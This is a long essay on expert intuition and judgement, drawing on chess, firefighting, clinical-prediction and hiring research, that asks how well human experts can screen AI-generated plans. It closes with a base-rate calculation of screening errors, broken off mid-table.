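The difference was statistically significant between rapid and classical games but not between rapid and blindfold games. Chabris and Hearst called the effect of time substantial and concluded that both recognition and search matter. Gobet, whose reply reports these figures, agreed that both matter but interpreted the numbers differently. In rapid games, players had about a sixth of the time and made 36.5% more blunders, which is fewer than two extra per 1,000 moves. He thought a player who depended mainly on search would have done worse.

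Both readings are fair. The extra blunders were rare, but a single blunder can lose a game. The method also missed smaller mistakes, which Gobet thinks decide more games than blunders do at this level, so playing quickly could do more harm than the table shows.

Another way to limit analysis is to keep the player's mind busy. The Dreyfuses had an international master add up dictated numbers while playing a slightly weaker master, and reported that the international master more than held his own. Gobet and Chassy object that the brothers gave too few details to evaluate this informal test. They cite larger, controlled experiments in which players chose considerably worse moves when a second task occupied their conscious attention. Those experiments used tactical positions, so players may still be able to make good strategic judgements while distracted.

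Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, tested the value of deliberation more directly. They compared the first move that players considered in tactical problems with the move they chose after thinking. Experts' first ideas may be good, but the players, including the experts, chose better moves after deliberating.

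Other researchers have defended the first idea. Medvegy and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, asked 34 players to choose a move quickly, then suggest other candidates, and finally pick the best. Players suggested about three moves on average and often kept the first. The quality of the moves fell from the first to the second to the third. Time pressure did not hurt the strongest players, but weaker ones struggled with tactics, especially when hurried.

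*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with 92 players who were mostly below that elite level. The players' first moves were not clearly better than their later ones. Their quick choices were no worse than their considered ones, but they too were vulnerable in tactical positions under time pressure. Both studies used the same four positions, and one had six good alternatives, so deliberation could improve little there.

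These findings conflict less than they seem to. A player's first idea can be better on average than the second, and comparing the two can still be worthwhile. Suppose the first idea is good 60% of the time and the second, independently, 40%. Then at least one is good 76% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.6). A player who can tell which is good will do better than one who always takes the first, but a player who can't may do worse by switching.

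### Can experts give reasons for what they see?

Barbara Montero and the chess master C. D. A. Evans took almost the opposite position to the Dreyfuses. According to Gobet's *Three Views on Expertise* (2017), they hold that experts consciously follow rules and can justify what they do. These rules range from the broad, such as "control the centre", to the highly specific, such as which square suits a rook in one variation of one opening. On this view, even a sudden intuition has reasons behind it. A player who instantly sees that a sacrifice will work can explain that it usually does in that kind of position.

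Chess books are full of such rules, so experts can put some of their knowledge into words. But the reason an expert gives afterwards may not be what produced the decision. In one eye-tracking study, players who said they were looking for a better solution kept looking at the squares relevant to the one they had already found. Gobet therefore separates how experts decide from how they justify their decisions. In *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2012), he calls both positions too extreme and argues that expertise combines intuition with deliberate search.

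This matters when an expert rejects an AI-generated plan but can't explain why. If Montero and Evans are right, colleagues can reasonably ask for an argument and discount the objection if the expert can't give one. If Gobet is right, they would sometimes dismiss a correct warning this way, because the expert may have recognised a pattern that is hard to put into words.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson objected to the Dreyfus account for a different reason. He held that people usually stop improving at everyday skills once those skills become automatic, whereas the best performers keep enough conscious control to find and correct their weaknesses. They do this through deliberate practice, which means working on particular aspects of performance with feedback. *Expert intuition*, a chapter that draws on Ericsson's research, adds that experience alone does not guarantee skill and that some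 recognised experts perform no better than others.

Rousse and Dreyfus disagree with Ericsson and Montero about everyday skills. They think driving is continuous with elite chess, because people develop an intuitive familiarity with typical situations in both. But they also say that masters hold back their usual response and try another, which is close to Ericsson's view of how the best performers improve. The two sides disagree more about ordinary experts. Ericsson thinks a professional with twenty years of fluent routine may have stopped learning long ago.

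*Against a “Mindless” Account of Perceptual Expertise* examines visual recognition, the part of expertise where Dreyfus's account should be strongest. Much of the evidence supports his account. Experts take in familiar objects as wholes, quickly and without deciding to, and sometimes cannot stop even when it hurts their performance.

But what experts know also affects what they notice. A radiologist who knows the patient is a gymnast or hurdler is better at detecting subtle pelvic fractures, which are common in those sports. The critique also cites a brain-imaging experiment in which people answered different questions about the same picture, such as whether a cow was natural or man-made and which way the image was tilted. Activity in high-level visual areas changed with the question.

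This counts against Hubert Dreyfus's later claim that experts perceive without concepts or attention. It counts less against the idea of a perspective, since the Dreyfuses always held that a person's goal affects what stands out. On either version, someone checking a plan who knows the background and is looking for a particular kind of fault may see things they would miss in a general read-through.

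### Is a quick look enough?

Chess players use intuition both to come up with a few moves worth considering and to help judge the positions those moves lead to. When a tool supplies ten plans, the expert doesn't have to come up with them. Evidence that experts' first ideas are good is therefore only indirect evidence that they can screen someone else's. The expert mostly has to test the plans, and the chess studies find that time helps with testing.

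How much recognition helps probably depends on the fault. An expert who has met many similar plans and learned how they turned out may see at a glance that a plan has the wrong overall shape. Other faults resemble chess tactics, and the expert has to follow the steps through to find them. For example, each step of a building schedule may look sensible, but the fourth requires a permit that will not arrive until after the sixth. CHUMP was weak in tactical positions and hurried players had trouble with them, which suggests that experts who rely on recognition alone will often miss such faults.

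Experts can look at something for longer without analysing it. In studies of radiologists, the most common kind of missed abnormality was one the radiologist had looked at for a relatively long time. The radiologist had apparently noticed something unusual but still decided that nothing was wrong. Extra time is more likely to help if the expert uses it to work out consequences or check a specific doubt.

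Quick judgements can also lead experts to reject good options. In the last game of a 2006 match between the world champion Vladimir Kramnik and the program Deep Fritz, grandmasters commenting on the game thought a series of the program's moves primitive and naive. Gobet and Chassy report that the moves turned out to have deep strategic implications, and Deep Fritz won. This is only one game, but in it skilled players dismissed machine-generated options because they looked wrong.

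Time for analysis therefore appears to be part of expert skill, at least when a plan's faults can be found only by working through its consequences. Rousse and Dreyfus allow for this when they describe experts who deliberate because the stakes are high and there is time. An expert who has thirty seconds for each of ten plans may still give useful warnings, but the lack of a warning doesn't mean a plan has been checked.

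## When can an expert's intuition be trusted?

In 2009, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from opposing traditions, published a joint answer to this question in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under time pressure, usually by thinking of one plausible action and imagining how it would turn out (a process called recognition-primed decision). Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition misled people, including professional statisticians. They wrote that they had expected to disagree on many issues but agreed most of the time. They concluded that an intuition should be assessed by the setting it applies to and how the expert learned that setting, rather than by how sure the expert feels, which is a poor guide.

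Both accepted a definition of intuition by Herbert Simon, whose work with Chase led to the chunk theory of chess skill. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. On this view, a nurse senses that a baby is ill in much the same way that someone notices a friend looks tired.

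### The two conditions

The first condition is a high-validity environment, where cues have a stable relationship to outcomes. If intuition is recognition, an expert needs such cues to recognise. A burning building probably shows some sign before it collapses. A trader is unlikely to be able to predict from public information how a particular share will do, because the price would already reflect any information that useful. Outcomes in a high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but with practice they get better at identifying favourable bets.

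The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which means long practice with quick, clear feedback. Neither condition depends on Simon being right about how recognition works. The Dreyfuses also trace intuition to past cases and their outcomes, so on either account an expert who never learns the outcomes has little basis for intuition.

Kahneman and Klein's example of intuition that meets both conditions comes from neonatal intensive care. Nurses there could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. The researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with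 nurses at another hospital, and new nurses now learn the cues in training. Interviews like these can uncover real cues, but they don't show how many healthy babies the nurses worried about or how many infections they missed.

### Which professions develop real expertise?

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts partly because they studied different ones. Psychologists who studied thinking had mostly looked at experts in fields with stable subject matter, such as physics, while those who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Kahneman and Klein summarise Shanteau's review of which occupations showed real expertise.

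| Good performance | Poor performance | Good at some tasks, poor at others |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

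The occupations in the first column tend to have predictable outcomes, good feedback and material that doesn't change while the expert judges it. Most occupations in the second involve predicting what people will do.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, shows how a low-validity task limits experts. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used personality-test profiles of 11 scores each to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg then calculated the weighted sum of the scores that best predicted that clinician's ratings. This model reflected only how the clinician usually weighed the scores, because it was built without the patients' real diagnoses. Yet 25 of the 29 models predicted those diagnoses better than the clinicians they were based on.

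The margin was small. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, against 0.31 for the typical model. Goldberg explains the gap with two equations:

accuracy of the clinician = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

accuracy of the model = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ how well the model predicts the clinician's ratings. G is the correlation between the predictions of those two sums. C measures whether the clinician sees anything real in the profile that a weighted sum leaves out. The average values were 0.46 for Rₑ, 0.77 for Rₛ, 0.68 for G and 0.08 for C. The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. For the clinician, multiplying this by 0.77 lowers it by about 0.07, and the second term adds back about 0.05. So the clinicians picked up a little that the formula missed, but they lost more by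 departing from their own usual weighting. Goldberg attributes the loss mainly to inconsistency, since a tired or distracted person may rate the same profile differently on another day. Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings, which cancels much of this inconsistency, raised the correlation to 0.35.

The pattern extends well beyond one test. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared human judgement with formulas or statistical rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas and rules were clearly better in 63 studies, people were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. On average, the formulas and rules were about 10% more accurate.

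Kahneman and Klein don't think these results prove that experts are incompetent. The tasks were mostly noisy or complex, and the formulas were often wrong too. Formulas can detect weak cues and apply them the same way every time, which people find hard. An expert can do worse than a formula and still be much better than a novice. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually compare experts with their peers, while those in Kahneman's compare them with the best available model, so the two groups can judge the same expert differently.

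The idea of validity is open to the same objection as the Dreyfuses' "normal situations". If an environment counts as low-validity only because experts do badly in it, the first condition doesn't explain why they do badly. Goldberg's Rₑ partly answers this objection because it measures how well the available cues predict the outcome without using anyone's judgement. However, cues may combine in ways that a weighted sum can't capture, and calculating Rₑ requires a reference standard for many similar cases.

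### Misleading feedback and uneven skill

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called settings where this happens "wicked environments". His example was an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, apply the term to any setting where feedback is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. Emergency doctors, for example, see how a patient responds at first but often not what happens months later.

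Even in a good environment, skill may cover only part of a job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can be skilled at valuing a company's shares but have almost no ability to predict how the price will change. The two tasks use the same knowledge and may feel similar to the analyst, which makes it hard to see where the skill ends.

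### Confidence and the sense that something is wrong

People can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or from a mental shortcut. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10. About half the students at top American universities gave that answer, although a few seconds of arithmetic would have shown it was wrong. Larrick and Feiler report that people who say they are 90% sure of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

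Weather forecasters are an exception. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They make similar forecasts every day and see the result within 24 hours, so they have had many chances to check their confidence against the weather that followed.

Kahneman and Klein suggest that people's confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality, so flimsy and repetitive evidence can make them very sure. This is a particular risk with AI-generated options, which tend to be coherent and often contain the same claims.

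Kahneman and Klein count noticing that something doesn't fit as a mark of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, realise that a patient's symptoms match no familiar disease and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Experience can teach them to notice when something in the outside world breaks a pattern. Judging whether their own intuition is sound is harder, because they would have to detect where it came from, which people do badly.

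An expert's unease about a plan therefore deserves more weight than the same expert's confidence in one. But unease still depends on the expert having learned the pattern, and an unusual option may be good. Grandmasters discovered this after dismissing Deep Fritz's moves.

### Do AI-generated options have valid cues?

Kahneman and Klein wrote before generative AI, so applying their conditions to AI-generated options is an inference. Some cues should carry over. A beam too thin for its load is a fault whether a person or an AI designed it, so an engineer's experience with thin beams remains useful. Other cues, such as polished writing, were useful only because good work took effort, so they should be less reliable for judging AI-generated options.

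Evidence suggests that such cues have weakened. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. Among recent papers with no sign of AI assistance, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers that appeared to be AI-assisted, they were less likely to. The researchers found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Their detection of AI use was imperfect, their data ended in June 2024, and they could not show that AI caused the change. Still, a reviewer who took sophisticated prose as a good sign would have been misled about the AI-assisted papers.

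Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found a similar change on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short coding jobs. Before language models spread, applicants who tailored their proposals closely to the job tended to put in more effort and were more likely to complete the work. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. After they spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the applicant would finish the job. In a simulation where written proposals carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

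Experienced judges can adapt to such a change. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website after it introduced a tool that wrote applications automatically. The correlation between tailoring and employers' decisions to contact an applicant fell by 52%, starting in the first month. It fell further among employers who had recently hired for similar work, and employers gave more weight to applicants' past reviews. However, three months of recent hiring is a loose definition of experience. The researchers also found no change in how many jobs workers completed, so it isn't clear that relying less on tailoring helped employers choose better.

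An expert who compares ten options from one tool may find polish useless because all ten have it. Some of the expert's usual cues may also be missing. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, written lists of the features in the photographs, or both. Reading the list first helped junior doctors but made family doctors and dermatologists less accurate, apparently because it disrupted their usual way of looking. An expert who normally inspects a building site or talks to a patient may also be less accurate when judging a written plan.

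### What does a rejected option teach?

Feedback on AI-generated options is often one-sided, because people seldom try the ones an expert rejects. Similarly, Larrick and Feiler note that managers see how the people they hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. A manager who favours graduates of elite universities therefore can't tell whether this works. Shop managers who sell out of a product know that demand exceeded their stock, but not by how much. Experiments show that people in this position come to underestimate demand, even with training and a financial incentive to be accurate.

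These are analogies, but the logic seems to apply directly to screening. An expert may learn a new warning sign from each accepted plan that fails. If that sign doesn't actually predict failure, the expert will still reject the plans that would have shown this. Over time, the expert may become stricter without becoming more accurate.

A plan's success can also mislead the expert who chose it, because colleagues will correct its faults and work to make it succeed. The expert may then credit the original judgement, much as the physician credited his instinct for detecting typhoid.

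### How long do warning signs last?

Practice helps only if what the expert learned remains true. Larrick and Feiler estimate that high-level expertise takes thousands of hours of experience. At 40 hours a week, 3,000 hours take about a year and a half. AI tools can change much faster. Cui and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after GPT-3.5. Many useful skills take far less than 3,000 hours to learn, but an expert who has just learned that a tool tends to cite building regulations that don't exist may find that the next version gets the regulations right and makes a different kind of mistake.

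The direct evidence on this point concerns style. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) compares how the writing in more than 600,000 scientific abstracts was changing before and after 2022. The shift went beyond a few telltale words. For example, abstracts in every field examined increasingly used longer words and became harder to read. Changes in how scientists write other than LLM use may have contributed. A reader who learned to judge abstracts before 2022 would be applying that experience to different prose.

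It is less certain whether the substantive errors change as quickly. Some may persist through many versions because developers train successive models in similar ways. An expert's knowledge of the subject should also stay useful longer than knowledge of a particular tool's habits. Warning signs based on what a particular model usually gets wrong are the most likely to become outdated.

### A favourable case: code with tests

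Larrick and Feiler compare the best learning environment to a video game, which has consistent rules, immediate results and an easy restart after every failure. Writing code with automated tests comes close. A programmer might ask a tool for four versions of a function, mark the ones that look wrong, and then run the tests on all four. After 50 such tasks, the programmer has checked 200 judgements against test results.

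The programmer can test the rejected versions too. If the programmer marked 90 versions as wrong and 30 of them passed, a third of the rejections were probably mistaken. A hiring manager almost never gets a figure like that. When a new model comes out, the programmer can repeat the tests within days and learn which warning signs still predict errors.

The skill that develops may be narrow. A program can pass every test and still be insecure or difficult to maintain, and those faults may not appear for months. The programmer could become very good at predicting test results but remain poor at judging security, with no clear sense of where one skill ends and the other begins. Programmers also have less need for intuition about faults that tests can catch, because automated screening doesn't depend on anyone staying attentive. Their judgement matters most for faults that the tests miss, and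 feedback on those faults is slower.

### An unfavourable case: long-range strategy

Now suppose a company asks the same tool for ten plans for the next ten years. Choosing among them requires forecasting markets, technology and politics. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated specialists were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the task, since large historical events depend on too many accidents, such as the sex of the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

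A company's future may be more predictable than world politics, but the feedback is still poor. The company will adopt one plan at most, so it will never learn how the other nine would have turned out. The result will arrive years later and will also depend on luck, the economy and the people who carried out the plan. Few executives make enough decisions of this kind to learn from them, and by the time they know the result, the company will probably be using a different AI tool. An executive who feels certain that one of the ten plans is right therefore has little reason to trust that feeling.

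The executive may still be able to reject some of the plans. One plan might assume that a factory will open in eight months when similar factories took the company two years, or underestimate the cost of hiring engineers. The executive has probably seen many such estimates tested against results, so a sense that the numbers are wrong deserves attention. That experience helps much less in choosing between two plans whose numbers both look right.

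## Does skill at doing the work make someone good at judging it?

Most experts acquire their intuition by doing the work and seeing how it turns out. An executive who notices that a plan allows too little time to build a factory probably learned to do so by building factories. When experts judge AI-generated options, they have to apply that intuition to ideas that are not their own. Klein's research on fire commanders gives some reason to doubt that the intuition carries over, because the commanders hardly ever chose from a list of options.

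### How fire commanders decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 American fire officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about difficult incidents they had handled. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then went back over it to find decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. They found 156 decision points, and the officers had made more than three-quarters of these decisions in under a minute.

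The researchers expected to hear about hard choices, but the officers rarely felt that they had chosen anything.

| How the officer reached the decision | Decision points |
|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation and acted | 127 |
| Consciously weighed options against each other | 18 |
| Worked out a new option for an unfamiliar situation | 11 |
| Chose among options that someone else supplied | 0 |

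Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week. The local officers had never faced anything like it and mostly decided in groups, sometimes over several hours.

Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In this model, the officer first recognizes the scene as a typical case, such as an ordinary house fire. The officer then knows what to aim for, which cues to watch and what should happen next, and a typical action comes to mind. If there is time, the officer imagines carrying out the action and gives the order if no problem comes up. If there is a problem, the officer tries to adjust the action, and if that fails, considers the next most typical one. The officer chooses the first action that seems likely to work, and so never ranks several actions against each other.

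In one incident, a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down, barely conscious, on the supports of a road sign. Two firefighters were holding her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he realised that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a standard strap for the same reason and could not think of a simple way to use it differently. Finally he remembered ladder belts, which firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders and which fasten from behind. He had considered four options, one after another, in less than a minute.

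The belt turned out to be a poor choice. Firefighters wear it over heavy coats, and the woman was slender. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope tied to her wrists.

Klein and colleagues studied how the officers decided and did not measure whether they decided well. They relied on the officers' memories and did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. When an officer couldn't name an alternative, the interviewers sometimes suggested one. But the researchers looked for deliberate comparisons first and described a decision in another way only when they found none, which makes the small number of comparisons more convincing. Kahneman and Klein report that later studies found the same pattern in system design, military command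 and the management of offshore oil installations.

### Are the first ideas the best ones?

Stopping at the first workable idea makes sense only if early ideas tend to be good. This can be tested in chess, because strong players can rate each move. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) found that the moves players thought of earlier tended to be better than later ones.

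Johnson and Raab tested the same idea with teenage handball players in *Take The First* (2003). They showed each player a video of an attack, froze it after 10 seconds and asked for the first option that came to mind, such as a shot or a pass to a particular teammate. The player then had 45 seconds to study the frozen picture, suggest more options and pick the best. Four coaches from professional-level teams later rated the options.

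*Simple Heuristics that Help Us Win* (Bennis and Pachur, 2011) reports that the coaches considered players' first options appropriate markedly more often than later ones. Players stuck with their first option about 60% of the time, but they would have done better to stick with it every time, because their first options were better on average than their final choices. Johnson and Raab's explanation is that experience strengthens the link in memory between a situation and the actions that suit it, so the better actions come to mind sooner.

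Even children show this pattern. In *A Developmental Perspective on Option Generation and Selection*, Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues tested 73 boys aged 6 to 13 from a professional soccer academy four times over 18 months. The boys suggested about two options per scene, usually with the better one first. When they had 7.5 seconds instead of 30, they suggested fewer but better options.

Other results are less favourable to first ideas. In the chess study by Raab and colleagues, players' first moves were not clearly better than their later ones, and players kept their first move only 37% of the time. Among 54 handball players in *When to blink and when to think*, those who preferred intuition made faster and better choices than those who preferred to deliberate. But in *Elite Players Invest Additional Time for Making Better Embodied Choices*, where handball players responded with real movements,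 elite players took longer than amateurs and chose better. Early ideas therefore seem a good guide in many familiar situations, though even elite players may gain from a little more time.

In all of these experiments, the players worked out what to do for themselves. Johnson and Raab designed theirs that way because they thought most research on decisions left out an important part of many real decisions by giving people a ready-made set of alternatives. AI tools have now made choosing from a ready-made set an ordinary part of skilled work.

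### What a list asks of an expert

A fire commander's first idea has in a sense already been tested, because it draws on years of experience with similar fires. The order in which later ideas come to mind is also informative. The options in an AI-generated list don't come from the commander's experience, and their order reflects, at most, the tool's estimate of their quality.

A commander who can imagine how their own plan will unfold can probably do the same for a plan from another person or a machine. But to judge a list of ten plans, they may have to do this up to ten times and then compare the ones that seem workable. Commanders almost never had to make that comparison, so their success shows little about how well they would do it.

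An expert might go through a list of options as a commander goes through ideas, taking them in order and stopping at the first that would work. This is a reasonable way to find an acceptable plan quickly but a poor way to find the best one, since the expert may accept the second plan and never read the seventh. Basu and Savani (2017), in *Choosing One at a Time?*, found that people made better decisions when they saw their options together than one at a time.

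Coming up with options may also depend on different mental processes from choosing between them. Morris et al. argue that the two rely on distinct forms of value, so what brings an option to mind differs from what leads a person to select it. If so, an expert could have excellent first ideas and still be average at choosing from a list.

Another of the fire officers' stories suggests that acting may also help an expert notice trouble. An officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house became very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. The fire was in the basement, and within a minute the floor collapsed.

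The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he noticed a mismatch, because in a typical house fire the heat, the noise and the effect of the water go together. He had already judged what kind of fire it was and acted on that judgement, so he had a definite expectation to compare with events. An expert who reads a finished plan without first forming a view of the problem has less to compare it with.

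### When judging is easier than making

Some answers are hard to find but easy to recognise. Few people can quickly rearrange the letters of "carthorse" into another English word, but anyone who sees "orchestra" can confirm that it works. Similarly, the commander in the overpass rescue didn't think of the rope in time, but he had no trouble seeing that it would have been better. If someone had suggested it during the rescue, he would probably have accepted it at once.

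Kahneman and Klein note that mediocre chess players often don't consider the best moves, so they never get to judge them. A weaker grandmaster may likewise miss a stronger player's idea but understand it once the stronger player goes through the moves. An AI-generated list could help experts in the same way, by including a good option they wouldn't have thought of.

However, when a stronger player explains an idea to a grandmaster, that player has already picked out the moves that matter, and the grandmaster can test the idea by looking for a reply that refutes it. A language model can also explain its plans, but it may explain a poor plan as fluently as a good one. Many fields also have no equivalent of an opponent's reply, so the expert has no quick way to test the explanation.

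Rousse and Scapini describe someone who judged work she could not have done herself. Maya, an accountant at a restaurant chain, had three months to build a live revenue-reporting system in Power BI, a program for analysing and displaying data. She had worked in restaurant accounting for 15 years but had never used Power BI, and she thought she would need two years of courses to become even a beginner. She asked ChatGPT to write the code, but at first she pasted it in and nothing worked as promised.

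She made progress when she began asking ChatGPT to teach her the steps and checking every result against her own Excel reports and the company's accounting system. Sometimes she asked for figures for particular days and got them for the whole fiscal year. She caught such errors because she knew roughly what the figures should be and had records to confirm it.

Maya could check the code's results against independent records. This let her spot a wrong total, but not tell whether the code would still work after a change to the database or whether it exposed private data. She also had trouble with the structure of the data, so she turned to a WhatsApp group, where a financial controller in Mexico City walked her through his approach. She said ChatGPT could write code, but only "someone who's been there" could tell her that her company's database needed a different design.

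This is one success, from a consulting project that one of the two authors led. It shows that people can sometimes judge work they could not produce, but not how often someone with less complete records would misjudge it.

### When the judge has to find the fault

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that verification is not easier than generation in general. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Checking is harder here because the checker must handle any program, whereas the writer can choose one whose behaviour is obvious.

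This is an extreme case, and most real programs are much easier to check, but the same difference appears in ordinary work. An engineer designing a bridge can choose a layout that is easy to analyse, while an engineer reviewing someone else's design has to analyse it however awkward it is.

Skill at doing the work should help a judge most when they have to discover a fault without a test or a set of records to reveal it. An expert can confirm that "orchestra" is right by checking one set of letters, but to confirm that a plan has no serious fault, they have to consider every important way it could fail. Suppose an AI tool drafts a contract that says nothing about what happens if a supplier goes bankrupt. Every sentence in the draft may be correct, so to reject it a lawyer has to think of the missing clause, just as they would if they were writing the contract from scratch.

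Knowing one solution can make it harder to find a better one. In an eye-tracking study by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), chess players kept looking at the squares relevant to a solution they had already found. The positions also had a better, less familiar solution, which the players believed they were looking for. In a companion paper, Bilalić et al. (2008) relate the problem to a distinction from Gestalt psychology between reproductive thinking, which applies what a person already knows, and productive thinking, which goes beyond it. Creative work needs prior knowledge, but that knowledge can also keep a person using familiar methods.

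These players had to find the better solution themselves. They would probably have recognised it if someone had shown it to them, so the experiment is mainly evidence about searching. It applies to judging when an expert has to look for a hidden fault, or for a better plan that the tool left out. In both cases, the expert may believe they are examining a plan critically while still attending mostly to the features that made it attractive.

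People also skip easy checks, so the fact that a judgement is easy to check is reassuring only if someone checks it. The students who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong could have found their mistake by adding the two prices. People skip easy checks even when the stakes are much higher. Gobet mentions a conman who bought £15 gadgets for finding golf balls and sold them as weapon detectors for £10,000 each. He earned more than £55 million, and the devices caused thousands of deaths in Iraq. A buyer could have exposed the fraud by hiding a weapon in one of several identical boxes and seeing whether the device found it more often than chance.

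### Learning by doing and learning by talking

Many people judge work for a living without doing it, including coaches, editors and managers. *Does Playing Experience Improve Coaching?* compared soccer players and coaches, each at two levels of skill, on a test in which they suggested options for a situation and chose one. Players and coaches differed in how many options they suggested, but the four groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their first or final choices. The study was too small to rule out a real difference, especially in the final choices. Participants also chose among their own options, so the study didn't test how well they would judge someone else's.

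The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with practitioners, as Collins did with physicists who study gravitational waves. Someone with interactional expertise can follow a technical argument, ask good questions and understand why practitioners disagree, without being able to run the experiments.

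People who can talk about a skill can't necessarily use it. Gobet quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a chess player who memorises every rule and maxim a clever opponent can offer, recites them correctly and still plays stupidly. Ryle's player lacks the ability to apply the maxims to the position on the board. A judge needs some of that ability too, because someone can know that a certain fault is serious and still fail to recognise it in a particular case.

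At a fire in a plastics factory, firefighters on the roof reported that it felt spongy, a sign that fire may be burning directly underneath. The commander climbed up to check, because any roof can feel spongy to inexperienced people. He agreed and ordered everyone off. Klein and colleagues write that nobody can describe what a spongy roof feels like, and that firefighters learn it only by walking on both spongy and firm roofs. Someone who had spent years talking with firefighters would know that a spongy roof is dangerous, but could not have told whether this one was spongy.

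How much hands-on experience matters depends on the option being judged. Someone with only interactional expertise may notice that a research proposal ignores a well-known objection, since practitioners discuss such objections openly, but is less likely to notice that a proposed repair leaves no room for a mechanic's hands. Language models learn largely from text, so their plans may be weakest on the points that practitioners rarely write down. If so, a manager who learned the field through conversation would tend to miss the model's mistakes on those points, and someone who has done the repair would be the better judge.

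Organisations often choose judges by reputation. Gobet distinguishes expertise based on reputation from expertise based on performance, which researchers can reproduce in a test. But even a strong performance record may cover a different task from judging. An architect's successful buildings are evidence of skill at designing. To assess how well the architect judges designs, an organisation would need to compare the architect's decisions to accept or reject them with how good they really were, and few organisations keep such a record.

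## What happens to errors as the number of candidates grows?

An organisation that did keep such a record could describe an expert's screening with two numbers, the share of good candidates the expert accepts and the share of poor ones the expert rejects. Even if both are 90%, the share of poor work among the accepted candidates also depends on how much of the tool's output is good.

### Screening when good candidates are rare

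Suppose an expert accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of poor ones. If a tool produces 1,000 candidates and half are good, the expert accepts 450 good ones and 50 poor ones, so 10% of the accepted candidates are poor. If only 50 of the 1,000 are good, the expert accepts 45 good ones and 95 poor ones at the same rates, so about 68% of the accepted candidates are poor.

Let p be the share of candidates that are good (the base rate), s the share of good candidates the expert accepts, and r the share of poor candidates the expert rejects. Then:

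poor share of accepted candidates = (1 − p)(1 − r) / [(1 − p)(1 − r) + p × s]

One remedy is to accept a candidate only if a second expert, equally accurate and judging independently, also accepts it. A good candidate then passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a poor one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

| Out of 1,000 candidates | 50% good, one expert | 5% good, one expert | 5% good, two experts |
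|---|---|---|---|
| Good candidates accepted | 450 | 45 | 40.5 |
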